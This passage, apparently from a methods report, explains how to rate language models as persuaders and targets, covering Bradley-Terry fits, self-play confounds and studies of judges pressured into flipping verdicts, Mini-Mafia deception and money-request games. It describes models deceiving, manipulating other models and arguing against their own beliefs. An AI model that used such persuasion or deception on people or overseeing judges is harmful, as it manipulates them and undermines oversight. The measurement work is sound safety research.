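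The two roles are harder to separate in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen students and nine versions of three language models held 192 debates on British politics. A debater won when the opponent conceded the point or withdrew their own opening claim. The resulting Bradley-Terry rating combines the ability to extract concessions with reluctance to make them.

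For a second ranking, 3,234 crowdworkers compared excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine LLM versions ranked above every student. In the ranking based on debate results, the LLMs did much worse and the students were competitive. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between rhetorical fluency and the formal strength of an argument. An agreeable model might also produce a similar gap by conceding debates in which it was arguing well. Allowing only one side to concede would help separate the two explanations.

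The students' individual ratings are also uncertain, because they averaged fewer than five debates each. A rating from five evenly matched debates has a standard error of about 155 Elo points, even if the opponents' ratings are known exactly.

### A separate rating for each role

The evaluator can instead treat every conversation as a contest between a persuader and a target. The persuader wins if the target's position moves past a threshold set in advance, and otherwise the target wins. Each model enters the table twice, with a strength *s* as persuader and a resistance *r* as target:

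**P(i moves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(rⱼ − sᵢ))**

Psychologists and educational researchers call this formula the *Rasch model*. In a school test, it gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. Here the persuader corresponds to the student and the target to the question.

The conversations that gave F, G and H equal ratings contain enough information to separate them. With G as the target, F's log odds of success are +1 and H's are −1, so F leads H by 2 logits. With H as the target, F's log odds are 0 and G's are −1, so F leads G by 1. The evaluator only needs to have recorded which model moved in each conversation.

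Adding 5 to every *s* and every *r* leaves each difference *s*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ the same, so this model too needs an anchor, such as an average resistance of zero. A persuader's strength then equals its log odds of persuading a target of average resistance, so a strength of 0.5 means a 62% chance of success. Any shift must be the same for both roles, because centering the strengths and resistances separately would change the predictions unless the formula also included a term for the overall success rate.

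If success requires a rise of 20 points instead of 10, fewer attempts succeed and every target looks more resistant, so ratings from tests with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to matches between a language model acting as a judge and a pair of conversations, one of which contains a planted flaw. The judge wins if it picks the better conversation and correctly identifies the flaw's location and type. Otherwise the pair wins. The 21 judges' ratings span almost 1,200 Elo points, and each pair gets a difficulty rating on the same scale.

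This approach works with incomplete tables. When Tang and colleagues refitted the ratings using a random tenth of their results, the judges' order hardly changed (rank correlation above 0.95). With a complete table, the ratings give the same order as a simple count of wins. A persuasion round robin without self-pairs leaves the table incomplete, so the fit is still useful there.

Tang and colleagues also removed 118 of 821 conversation pairs because every judge had been right or every judge had been wrong. Those pairs don't help to compare judges. When ranking persuaders, an evaluator can likewise leave out a target that none of them moves. But a report on susceptibility has to include that target, since its resistance may be the most important result.

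### Rival persuaders with the same target

In a third kind of contest, persuaders compete over one target. Both may speak to the same judge, or each may have a separate conversation with the same model. If persuaders *i* and *k* compete over target *j* and their effects are additive in logits, the target's resistance cancels:

**(sᵢ − rⱼ) − (sₖ − rⱼ) = sᵢ − sₖ**

An ordinary Bradley-Terry rating then measures persuader strength alone. One rating per model is enough, because the persuaders never act as targets.

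Ties can undo this cancellation. Suppose F and H each talk separately to the same target, and a persuader wins only if it succeeds and its rival fails. Many rating systems, including those of Robinson and colleagues and of Henniger and Poesia, count a tie as half a win for each side. The table shows the effect for an average target and a very resistant one:

| Target's resistance | F succeeds | H succeeds | Contests with a winner | F's lead, ties left out | F's lead, ties as half-wins |
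|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 347 Elo | 174 Elo |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 13% | 347 Elo | 35 Elo |

F wins 88% of the decided contests with either target. If the evaluator leaves out ties, the result with the resistant target is correct but takes more than four times as many contests as with the other target. If ties count as half-wins, F and H look almost equal with the resistant target. A version of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate term for ties also avoids counting them as half-wins, though the evaluator should check whether the rate of ties varies between targets.

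The target's influence also remains if some targets respond more strongly than others to the difference between two speakers. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied this in Mini-Mafia, a game for language models. One player is a mafioso who must hide this fact. Another is a detective who knows the mafioso's identity, and the third is a villager who knows neither role. After two rounds of discussion, they vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective are competing for the villager's vote. The paper's formula for the chance *p* that the mafioso escapes is:

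**log odds of p = v × (m − d)**

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at conveying the truth, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between the two skills. If the mafioso leads by one logit, it escapes 88% of the time when *v* = 2 but only 62% when *v* = 0.5. Ordinary Elo ratings would put the lead at 347 points in the first case and 87 in the second. A villager with *v* = 0 votes at random, and a negative *v* makes the less skilled player more likely to win.

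Of the ten models Costa and Vicente tested, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly as villager in 86% of games and Claude Sonnet 4 in 51%, about chance level. A tournament with Claude Sonnet 4 as the only villager would therefore show little difference between good and bad deceivers. Using several targets and estimating a sensitivity for each can correct for this. The evaluator then needs a second anchor, because doubling every *v* and halving every *m* and *d* changes no prediction. Costa and Vicente set the average *m* to 0 and the average *v* to 1.

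Speaking order also needs balancing when rivals share a conversation. Detectives in Mini-Mafia did 7 percentage points better when they spoke last. The evaluator can let each persuader speak last equally often, or add a term to the log odds for the last speaker's advantage.

### Ratings for arguing with and against a model's own beliefs

Researchers have proposed debates between AI systems as a way for weaker judges to supervise stronger models, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions without an agreed answer. They first measured what the debaters believed by asking four models each question five times and again in different wording. They kept the 145 questions, out of 300, on which every model was consistent.

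Each model then debated every other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge throughout. In *simultaneous* debates, the two debaters wrote each round's arguments without seeing the other's. In *sequential* debates, the second debater could respond to the first in the same round. The Elo ratings average zero in each format:

| Debater | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
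| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

GPT-4o and Gemini swap ranks between the formats. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. Having each model speak first in some debates reduces the effect of this advantage on the ratings, but some models may still make better use of speaking second than others.

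Carro and colleagues then split each model into two contestants, one for debates in which it defended its own belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models rated higher when defending their own beliefs. In the sequential format, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equal when doing so, so most of o3's 100-point overall lead over Claude came from debates in which the models argued against their own beliefs.

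An evaluator can also split ratings by other conditions that change how well a model persuades, such as whether the claim is true or false. For a safety assessment, the rating for arguing against a belief may matter more than the overall rating, because deliberate deception requires that skill.

The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. On average, Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of its judgments on a given question, whichever models were debating. Many of the questions were moral dilemmas to which well-behaved models tend to give similar answers, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications, so a debater defending its own belief would often be defending Haiku's too. Having both models argue each side makes the overall ratings fairer, but it doesn't remove this advantage from the comparison between believed and disbelieved positions.

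A second judge, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing the writer's beliefs. It rated arguments against the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments for it. This would be consistent with believed positions having an advantage because Haiku agreed with them, not because they were argued better. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments. Researchers could ask Haiku for its own answer before the debates, then compare the two ratings on questions where Haiku disagreed with the debater, which would help decide between these explanations.

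### Running updates that depend on the order of results

The name "Elo" also refers to an older procedure that updates ratings after every contest. Each contestant's new rating is:

**new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)**

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the predicted chance of winning. *Style Over Substance* (2023), which compared language models' answers, used *K* = 32, so no single contest could move a rating by more than 32 points.

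Updating Elo ratings after each contest gives later results more weight. For example, two equally strong persuaders might start at 1500 and meet 20 times. If the first wins ten contests and then loses ten, it finishes at about 1435 and its rival at 1565. If it loses ten and then wins ten, it finishes about 130 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all 20 results together, so it rates the two equally in either case.

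Evaluators can easily create such streaks by running one topic or target at a time. More contests don't solve the problem if *K* stays the same. In a simulation for *LLMEval* (2023), ratings still fluctuated after 100,000 rounds. A simple check, described in *Elo Uncovered* (2023), is to shuffle the same results many times and recalculate the ratings. *Style Over Substance* averaged its ratings over 10,000 random orders, which reduces the effect of order.

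Elo's running updates suit chess players, whose skill changes over the years. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between its first and last conversation, so a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results is the better choice.

### Persuaders that always win

A persuader that wins all its contests has no finite rating, because every increase in its rating makes the results more probable. If it wins ten out of ten contests against opponents that all have the same rating, a lead of 400 Elo points over them gives that record a probability of 39%, a lead of 800 gives about 90%, and a lead of 1,200 gives 99%. Software may stop at an arbitrary large number or report an error.

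A judge-persuasion experiment in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) had a related problem. Judges almost never changed their decisions in the control condition but often did under persuasion, a contrast so extreme that a logistic regression failed to converge. The researchers instead used a regression that estimates how many percentage points persuasion adds to the probability of a changed decision. This regression doesn't produce Elo ratings.

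Many rating systems add a *prior*, a penalty that pulls extreme ratings toward the middle. This keeps ratings finite, but their values then depend on how strong the penalty is. If the persuader with ten wins faced opponents with a known rating of zero, its rating would be about 284 Elo points under a prior with a standard deviation of one logit, and about 911 under a prior with a standard deviation of ten logits.

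If refitting with a weaker prior makes one persuader's rating jump while the others barely change, that persuader's record sets almost no upper limit on its strength. The report should then give a lower bound, such as "at least 300 points above the next model", and the evaluator can look for harder targets. For a target that nobody persuades, the report should give a lower bound on its resistance, and the evaluator can look for stronger persuaders.

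### Cycles and abilities that one rating hides

A single rating per model implies that if F usually beats G and G usually beats H, then F will usually beat H. Suppose instead that F beats G, G beats H, and H beats F, each 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. With 50 contests per pair, each observed win rate is almost three standard errors from the prediction.

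Differences in persuasive strength *s* and resistance *r* cannot by themselves create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because when two models try to persuade each other, the result depends only on each model's sum, *s* + *r*. A cycle larger than noise therefore points to effects of specific pairings, or to a change in the targets, topics or judges. Running more contests will confirm the cycle but won't produce a meaningful ranking.

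Evaluators can check the fit by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for each pair. A stricter check is to predict results that were left out of the fit. Costa and Vicente did this by leaving out a fifth of their model combinations at a time. The average squared error was 77% lower than for always guessing 50%, which is good evidence for their formula among the combinations they tested. The largest errors came where the formula gave the mafioso a high chance of winning.

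An overall rating can also hide differences between models when there is no cycle. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 social games and fitted separate ratings for each type of game. In matrix games, where players choose from a short list of moves, 26 pairs of models differed clearly. Five of those pairs were in the opposite order in the overall ranking. That ranking mostly followed the results of games with hidden roles. For a persuasion test, the evaluator can fit separate ratings for opinions, false claims and requests for money. If the order of two models clearly reverses between categories, an overall rating would mislead anyone interested in a particular use.

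### Ratings that change when new models join

Many leaderboards set the average rating to zero, so adding a model changes every other model's score. If Carro and colleagues added a debater rated 300 points above the old average, the average would rise by 60 and each of the original four debaters would lose 60 points. In the simultaneous table, o3 would fall from 110.7 to 50.7 even though its performance hadn't changed, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 would remain 97.8.

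Anchoring prevents this shift by fixing the ratings of one or more models. Henniger and Poesia fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000 because its name came first alphabetically. A single anchor is enough for one tournament, but any error in measuring that model moves all the other ratings together. Anchoring to the average of 15 baselines reduces this error. If each baseline's rating has an independent standard error of 20 points, the average has a standard error of about 5 points.

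In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rate models on Game Arena, a platform where language models play ten games against one another. When the pool grew from 23 models to 39, they kept the average rating of 15 unchanged models at its original value so that strong newcomers could not lower the whole group's ratings. None of the 15 moved more than one place relative to the others.

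The average stays fixed, but individual ratings can still move. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 310.6 to 283.6 as the field grew. New opponents may have exposed different weaknesses, but Plomecka and colleagues also retested eight models with updated software, which could have contributed to the drop or caused it. Persuasion ratings could also shift as new targets are added. If most of the new targets respond to emotional appeals, persuaders that use such appeals will gain on the others, and no anchor can remove that change.

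*When Elo Lies* (2026) raises a similar concern about ratings based on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The strength of the participants varies between the site's divisions, so the choice of contests can affect a language model's rating. In persuasion tests, an evaluator can check for a similar effect by comparing the rating differences among existing persuaders before and after new opponents join. Anchoring is enough if only the overall level has changed, but if the differences have changed too, the evaluator needs to state which opponents each published rating covers.

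When persuaders and targets have separate ratings, the evaluator can fix the average resistance of a few unchanged targets at a set value. This also fixes the level of the persuaders' ratings, because strength and resistance share one scale. The targets count as unchanged only if the model version, the prompt, the number of turns and the threshold for success all stay the same.

Adding new persuaders doesn't require a complete new tournament. Plomecka and colleagues added their 16 new models with 63% fewer games than a uniform schedule would have needed, by assigning fewer games to pairs whose order was already clear. Close pairs still need many games, because a persuader with a 40-point lead wins only 56% of the time. It takes about 300 decided contests for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

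Baseline models also become unavailable. Six Game Arena models were retired in early October 2026, before they could play against some of the models added later. An evaluator who plans to compare persuaders over several years needs more baseline targets than the minimum, including some with downloadable weights that no developer can withdraw or update.

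## What goes wrong when a model is tested against itself or its own family

Testing a model only against itself doesn't provide the variety of opponents that ratings and regressions need to separate its strength as a persuader from its susceptibility as a target. Including a self-pairing can also distort the results in a table that crosses persuaders with targets.

### One result and three unknowns

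When model *i* tries to persuade a copy of itself, the expected belief shift is:

**yᵢᵢ = μ + αᵢ + βᵢ + δᵢ**

The new term δᵢ is the *self-effect*, the extra movement, possibly negative, that occurs because the model faces itself. Raising the persuader effect αᵢ by 5 points and lowering the target effect βᵢ by 5 leaves the self-play prediction unchanged, and so does offsetting a change in either one with an opposite change in δᵢ. More self-play therefore can't separate the three.

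In the earlier round robin of models J, K, L and M, J and K both have a persuader effect of +6, but J's target effect is +9 and K's is −9. With an overall average of 20 and no self-effects, J would move itself 35 points and K only 17. L would move itself 20, so a self-play ranking would put it above K, even though K moves any given target 9 points further than L does.

The additive effects from Lech Mazur's benchmark predict a similar reversal. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro ranked 14th of 15 as a persuader and GPT-5.4 ranked first, but MiMo would score about 1.42 against itself and GPT-5.4 about 1.33. Seed2.0 Pro, almost exactly as strong a persuader as GPT-5.4, would score about 2.3 against itself because it is easy to persuade. These predictions assume no self-effect, and a self-effect of only 0.1 points in GPT-5.4's favor would put it back ahead of MiMo.

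Self-play also combines persuader strength and resistance in one result when the outcome is a win or a loss. A model with persuader strength *s* and resistance *r* has log odds of *s* − *r* of moving itself. Model F from the ratings example (*s* = 1, *r* = −1) would succeed 88% of the time and model H (*s* = −1, *r* = 1) only 12%, although their ratings, which measured *s* + *r*, were equal. An evaluator with a model's rating and self-play result could solve for *s* and *r* if there were no self-effects, but an unknown self-effect for each model leaves two equations with three unknowns.

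Comparisons between persuasion methods have the same weakness. One experiment in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* tested eleven psychological strategies with four models, each of which played both persuader and listener. Appeals to scarcity raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B by 15% over a plain prompt, while messages designed to be easy to process worked especially well for GPT-4o. The researchers interpret these patterns as evidence that particular models are susceptible to particular strategies. But Llama may write unusually good scarcity appeals, and only tests with other listeners could show whether it is also susceptible to them.

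### Three persuaders that also met themselves

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, provides the most detailed evidence on self-persuasion. It tested nine models as judges that classify content, for example as safe or unsafe, and measured how often each judge changed its first verdict under pressure. The 14 tasks covered safety, toxicity, political answers and the detection of AI-written text. Each task used a two-way verdict or a five-point scale, on which only a move of at least two points normally counted as a change.

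The pressure had six levels, each lasting up to ten turns:

- L1 asks whether the judge is sure.
- L2 gives a counterargument.
- L3 attributes the counterargument to an expert with 15 years of experience.
- L4 claims that three independent reviewers all disagree with the judge.
- L5 switches between the first four in random order.
- L6 uses another language model, which reads the conversation and writes each new challenge to fit the judge's last reply.

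L6 is the closest to an ordinary persuasion test. After ten turns, judges still held about 80% of their verdicts under each of the first three levels, but only about half under L6. The L6 persuaders were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4.1 Reasoning, and each challenged all nine judges, including itself. GPT-5 recorded the current verdict from the replies, and its readings agreed closely with a human's on 100 transcripts.

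The table shows how often each persuader changed the verdict:

| Persuader | Against itself | Against the developer's other models | Against other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% |

Claude Opus was most successful against itself and Grok was least successful against itself, so models do not always persuade themselves best.

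For Opus and GPT-5.4, the researchers also compare each persuader's success rate against itself with its rate against all other judges on six of the tasks. Opus did better against itself on all six, by 15.5 to 56.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 did better against itself by 4 to 18 points on five tasks and worse by 19 on the sixth. Its highest and lowest figures both come from WildGuard, a set of AI responses to adversarial prompts, one with the five-point scale and the other with the two-way verdict. With 100 items per task, each difference has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between those two figures.

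The researchers suggest that Opus may exploit implicit knowledge of how it reasons when it writes arguments. Opus was not told that it was facing a copy of itself. The persuader's prompt described the judge as another person, and the judge saw what looked like replies from an ordinary user.

### How much a soft target explains

Subtracting a persuader's success against others from its success against itself does not adjust for how easily the model yields to everyone. In the additive model, leaving out noise and pairing effects, the difference is:

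**self-pairing − average against others = [n/(n−1)] · βᵢ + δᵢ**

The factor n/(n−1) arises because a model's average against others leaves out the model itself. Suppose J moves itself 41 points instead of the predicted 35, and moves the other three models 23 points on average. J's susceptibility accounts for 12 points (4/3 × 9) of the 18-point difference between 41 and 23, and the self-effect accounts for only 6.

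*Jagged Judges* also reports how often each judge kept its verdict on each task, averaged over the six levels of pressure. The "softer by" columns below, calculated from those figures as a rough check, show how much more often the model gave up its verdict than the other eight judges did on average, in percentage points. A negative number means it gave up its verdict less often.

| Task | Opus: self minus others | Opus: softer by | GPT-5.4: self minus others | GPT-5.4: softer by |
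|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, two-way | +16 | 13 | −19 | −2 |
| WildGuard, five-point | +36 | 15 | +18 | 2 |
| Political answers, hedging | +57 | 45 | +7 | −9 |
| Political answers, refusal | +21 | 25 | +4 | 8 |
| AI-written text, two-way | +24 | 25 | +9 | 18 |
| AI-written text, five-point | +19 | 12 | +9 | 16 |
| Average | +29 | 22 | +5 | 6 |

Opus was easier to talk out of its verdicts than the other judges on all of these tasks. This general susceptibility accounts for about 22 points of its apparent 29-point advantage in persuading itself. The remainder averages about 6 points, but it ranges from −4 to +21 across tasks. The standard error of that average is about 4 points, so the true value could easily be zero. GPT-5.4's average advantage disappears after the same adjustment, although susceptibility explains neither of its WildGuard results.

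Grok's apparent immunity to itself also seems to reflect a general resistance to persuasion. Across all 14 tasks, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, more than any other judge, while the other eight averaged 62%. That 19-point difference matches the drop in its success as a persuader, from about 38% against the other judges to 19% against itself. Its resistance may partly come from the test settings. The OpenAI and Claude models ran with reasoning off, and the three judges that ran with it on, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and two Gemini models, were the three most stable.

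This check is approximate. Five of the six levels behind the softness figures used scripted challenges, while the self-persuasion rates come only from L6. The items that moved under L6 overlapped only modestly with those that moved under the other levels. So Opus could be softer than average when someone repeats a claim but not when a model answers its objections. A better adjustment would use the rates at which GPT-5.4 and Grok moved Opus under L6.

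The four-by-four game in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* shows a similar pattern. Falcon-3-7B had its highest success rates against listeners with weak resistance, including itself.

### Shared opinions and familiar wording

Two copies of a model also tend to start with the same opinion. In *Jagged Judges*, the persuader always argued against the judge's first verdict. Opus therefore usually had to argue against a verdict it would have reached too when the judge was its own copy, but sometimes defended its own view when the judge was another model.

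That difference should make self-persuasion harder. Carro and colleagues found an advantage for believed positions in debates, and it also appeared when a single model argued without an opponent. Shared opinions might therefore help explain GPT-5.4's −19 points, but they are a poor explanation for Opus's remaining advantage against itself.

Shared opinions cause a different problem in tests that assign sides without regard to the target's opinion. When a persuader defends a view that its copy already holds, the copy has little room to move toward it. An evaluator can control for both problems by comparing only items on which the persuader and all the targets gave the same opening answer, and having the persuader argue against that answer.

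Similarity might also help a persuader directly. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, most persuaders had more effect when their assigned persona shared attributes with the target's. But that similarity came from the prompts, which makes it different from what copies of a model share, such as habits of wording and reasoning.

An evaluator could separate the effect of wording from that of reasoning by having an unrelated model paraphrase every message before the target reads it. If the self-effect disappears, familiar wording probably caused it. If it remains, the choice of arguments is a better explanation, and the researchers' idea about self-knowledge becomes more plausible. The evaluator would need to check the paraphrases, because a careless one can weaken an argument as well as change its wording.

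Another test uses the probabilities the target assigns to the words of a message. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, records the probability each judge assigns to the words of the answer it is grading, then examines how the judge's estimated preference for its own family changes when the analysis includes that probability. Evaluators could do the same with persuasive messages if the target's developer provides access to the probabilities.

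The scripted levels, L2 and L3, offer a third test because the three persuaders wrote those arguments in advance, without seeing the judge's replies. If Opus has an advantage against itself only under L6, the advantage probably comes from answering its copy's objections. If it also has an advantage with the prewritten arguments, that would suggest that the arguments or their wording suit Opus.

### Adding self and family terms to the crossed model

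A crossed table can reveal a self-effect because the other cells show how strongly a model persuades and how easily it is persuaded. The simplest check compares two persuaders on the same targets. In the example, J moves L and M as far as K does. K moves J 35 points, so without a self-effect J should also move itself 35 points. If it moves itself 41, the self-effect is 6 points.

A regression makes all these comparisons at once. The evaluator adds one term for a model facing itself and another for a model facing a different model from the same developer:

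**post ~ pre + side + topic + same_model + same_developer + (1 | persuader) + (1 | target) + (1 | persuader:target)**

*Same_model* is 1 for a self-pairing and 0 otherwise. *Same_developer* is 1 for two different models from one developer and 0 otherwise, including for self-pairings, so each coefficient is relative to pairings of unrelated models. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates self-bias from family bias in this way for models that grade answers, while controlling for answer quality. Without that control, a judge whose own answers are worse than average can look fair because its favoritism offsets their lower quality. Similarly, a simple comparison can miss a positive self-effect in a model that is hard to persuade.

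The *same_model* coefficient is an average over models, so opposite self-effects can cancel out. An evaluator can also calculate each model's self-effect separately, but one unusual self-pairing may just be an ordinary pairing effect. A self-effect deserves attention only if it is large compared with the unexplained differences in the rest of the table.

Suppose cells differ from the additive prediction with a standard deviation of 10 points, from noise and pairing effects combined. In a full grid of *n* models that includes the self-pairs, the average self-effect then has a standard error of 10/√(n−1), ignoring the family term. That is 5 points for five models and 2.7 for fifteen. With the three persuaders and nine judges of *Jagged Judges*, it would be about 7 points, so a sizeable average self-effect could go undetected.

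Family effects are often harder to estimate because a developer may have only two or three models in the test. In *Jagged Judges*, only four of the 27 pairings are between different models from the same developer. Claude Opus did 15 points better against Claude Sonnet than against other developers' models, but Sonnet was also about 17 points more susceptible than those models. Susceptibility likewise accounts for GPT-5.4's 10-point advantage against two other OpenAI models.

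Grok-4.1 Reasoning is the exception. It did 19 points better against the non-reasoning Grok-4.1 than against other developers' models, even though the non-reasoning Grok-4.1 was slightly harder to influence than those models were on average. This might be a family effect, but with only one other Grok model to compare, it could equally be specific to that pair.

A shared developer is also a crude measure of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least similar susceptibility profiles of any two judges in the study, while Grok-4.1 Reasoning's profile closely resembled those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. An evaluator could replace the yes-or-no family term with a measured similarity, such as how often two models give the same opening answers.

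#### Comparing scores with and without these cells

The evaluator should also calculate persuader scores with all pairings, without self-pairings, and without either self-pairings or same-developer pairings. If the ranking changes, the report should give each version and name the models that moved.

Simple averages are a poor way to compare persuaders, with or without self-pairings. In *Jagged Judges*, Opus succeeded about 49% of the time and Grok-4.1 Reasoning 38% when self-pairings are left out and every other judge counts equally, a gap of 10.5 points. Including self-pairings changes the rates to 51% and 36%, a gap of 15 points. If there are no self-effects, the smaller gap is too small, because leaving out self-pairings removes an easily persuaded target from Opus's average and the hardest target to persuade from Grok's. The larger gap includes any self-effects. A regression that leaves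 out self-pairings avoids both problems because it adjusts for the targets each persuader faced. Keeping the self-pairings and giving each model its own self term in the regression produces the same persuader scores.

Removing the same-developer pairings as well can split a two-developer grid into unconnected groups unless it includes a shared outside target.

### When self-pairings are worth running

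If copies of one model will interact in deployment, testing the model against itself measures what the developer needs to know. *Jagged Judges* describes an automated moderation system in which one model judges content and another appeals the decision on behalf of the affected person. If the same model plays both parts, its success rate against itself predicts how often appeals will overturn verdicts. The developer doesn't need to separate persuader strength, susceptibility and self-effect to make that prediction.

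Those reversals would not necessarily improve the decisions. On tasks with known correct answers, 70% of the changes under L6 moved the judge away from the correct answer. Some of this is unavoidable if most first verdicts were right. A developer should therefore measure accuracy before and after the appeal, including in cases where the first verdict was wrong.

The test should use the same prompts as the planned system, because an instruction to be skeptical can change a target's resistance considerably. If the copies influence one another too much, the developer will need the crossed results to choose a remedy. If the model is easily persuaded in general, it needs protection from every persuader, and replacing the other copy with a different model would help little. If the self-effect is large, using two different models may solve much of the problem.

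Adding self-pairings to a round robin of 15 models also increases the number of conversations by only about 7%. Evaluators who include them should mark those cells and leave them out of the main persuader ranking, because that ranking is meant to predict how models affect audiences other than themselves.

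## How much depends on the target, and how many targets are enough

A ranking of persuaders can predict results with new targets only if it doesn't depend too heavily on the targets used to produce it. Crossed experiments measure this dependence by estimating how much outcomes vary between persuaders, between targets and between particular persuader-target pairs.

### A game in which one agent asks another for money

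Sadab and colleagues' tournament provides the most detailed figures. In each of its 1,049 games, a *requester* (the persuader) tries to raise money from a *holder* (the target) that has won $100 in a lottery. The holder may donate if it finds this reasonable, but its instructions prioritize keeping the money. Each agent sends up to ten messages, and a judge model records every sum the holder commits to giving. The fifteen agents include commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, small open models, and two small models the researchers trained on persuasive dialogues.

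Every agent plays both roles against every other, so the researchers could use the Social Relations Model to split the variance in the amount transferred. The last column below converts each share of the variance into a standard deviation, based on an overall standard deviation of about $33 per game.

| Source of variance | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | 46.7% | $22 |
| Requester | 2.1% | $5 |
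| Pairing | 3.0% | $6 |
| Wording of the appeal | 0.1% | $1 |
| Variation between games | 48.2% | $23 |

A requester one standard deviation better than average gets about $5 more per game, while a holder one standard deviation more generous than average gives away about $22 more. The most generous holder lost 84% of its money on average, and the least generous lost nothing. The average share that requesters obtained ranged only from 9% to 32%.

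Even that range overstates the differences between requesters. Qwen3-8B has the lowest average, but half of its games as requester ended without a transfer because its software connection failed. In the other half it raised about 18%. Leaving out the failed games lowered the requester share in the main regression from 1.9% to 1.2%, so the fault had produced about a third of the apparent variation between persuaders.

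### How the choice of models changes the split

These shares describe fifteen particular agents, and a different group would produce different ones. Three of the holders gave away less than 2% of their money on average. Every requester scores close to zero against them, so they increase the differences between holders and hide those between requesters. The two agents trained for persuasion increase the holder share from the other end, because they give money away easily. Sadab and colleagues recalculated the shares without these agents:

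| Games included | Holder | Requester | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.7% | 2.1% | 23 |
| Without the three toughest holders | 41.4% | 3.1% | 13 |
| Without the two persuasion-trained agents | 29.2% | 2.4% | 12 |
| Without either group | 22.3% | 4.3% | 5 |

An earlier tournament supports the lower estimate. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) introduced the game and had eight models play it, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model played every other model five times in each role, for a total of 280 games. The paper doesn't calculate variance shares, but its published averages allow a rough estimate. By that estimate, targets account for about 24% of the variance, persuaders for 4% and pairings for 2%. The remaining 70% is variation between games with the same persuader and target.

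The instruction to keep the money may also make the results depend more on the target. Some models may follow it more strictly than others, and that difference would count as a difference in resistance. Sadab and colleagues note that a neutral prompt, such as one asking the target to give what it judges reasonable, could reduce this dependence, but they did not test one.

The same instruction affects another of AREG's findings. All eight models had higher Elo ratings for resistance than for persuasion, by 216 points on average, which Sakhawat and Sadab interpret as a general advantage for the defender. On the Elo scale, a lead of 216 points means the target keeps about 78% of the money. The targets kept 80% on average, so the gap is mostly the average result expressed in other units. A prompt that made the targets more generous would shrink the gap even if every model argued as before.

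### Changing one side at a time

A small requester share could mean that all the requesters wrote similar appeals. To test this, Sadab and colleagues had them advocate for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in crisis in the other half. This changed the messages considerably, with requesters naming a protagonist in 80% of their turns when advocating for one person and in 44% when advocating for a group. Holders gave 20% of their money in the first case and 22% in the second, and a statistical test ruled out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that changing the appeal in this way made little difference, but messages written to exploit a particular holder's weaknesses might have a larger effect.

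Changing the holder had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always plays the persuader and so almost never declines a request. As a holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% afterwards.

The training changed the model's ability to persuade much less than its susceptibility. As a requester, it raised about 18% before training (leaving out the failed games) and 20% after. Adjusting for the missing self-pairings, which favored the original model, increases the gain from 2 points to about 7, with a standard error of about 5. A developer who tested the new model only as a persuader would have seen a small improvement and missed a 71-point increase in susceptibility.

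In another experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate successful players from the tournament. One copy learned from strong requesters and the other from holders that had given nothing. The table shows the share of the money that changed hands when the copies and the untrained model played one another:

| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
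| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Training the holder made over ten times as much difference as training the requester, but this comparison is biased against the requester. The untrained holder already gave away 90.6%, so a better requester could gain at most 9.4 points.

#### What resistant targets do first

Sadab and colleagues found that holders that gave no money in their first reply tended to lose the least overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between first-turn refusal and total losses. They counted any such reply as a refusal, including a request for proof. AREG counted only explicit refusals, identified by phrases such as "I will not", and found that these went with slightly weaker resistance (a correlation of −0.14), while requests for proof went with stronger resistance (0.38). The two results may not conflict, because the studies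 define refusal differently.

Twenty first replies per model predicted the order of the holders' losses in their other games almost as well as larger samples did. An evaluator could therefore use first replies to screen many candidates and choose a panel of targets that ranges from easy to hard to persuade. These replies answered many different requesters, so a screening test with one fixed opening request would need its own check.

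### Whether strong persuaders are also hard to persuade

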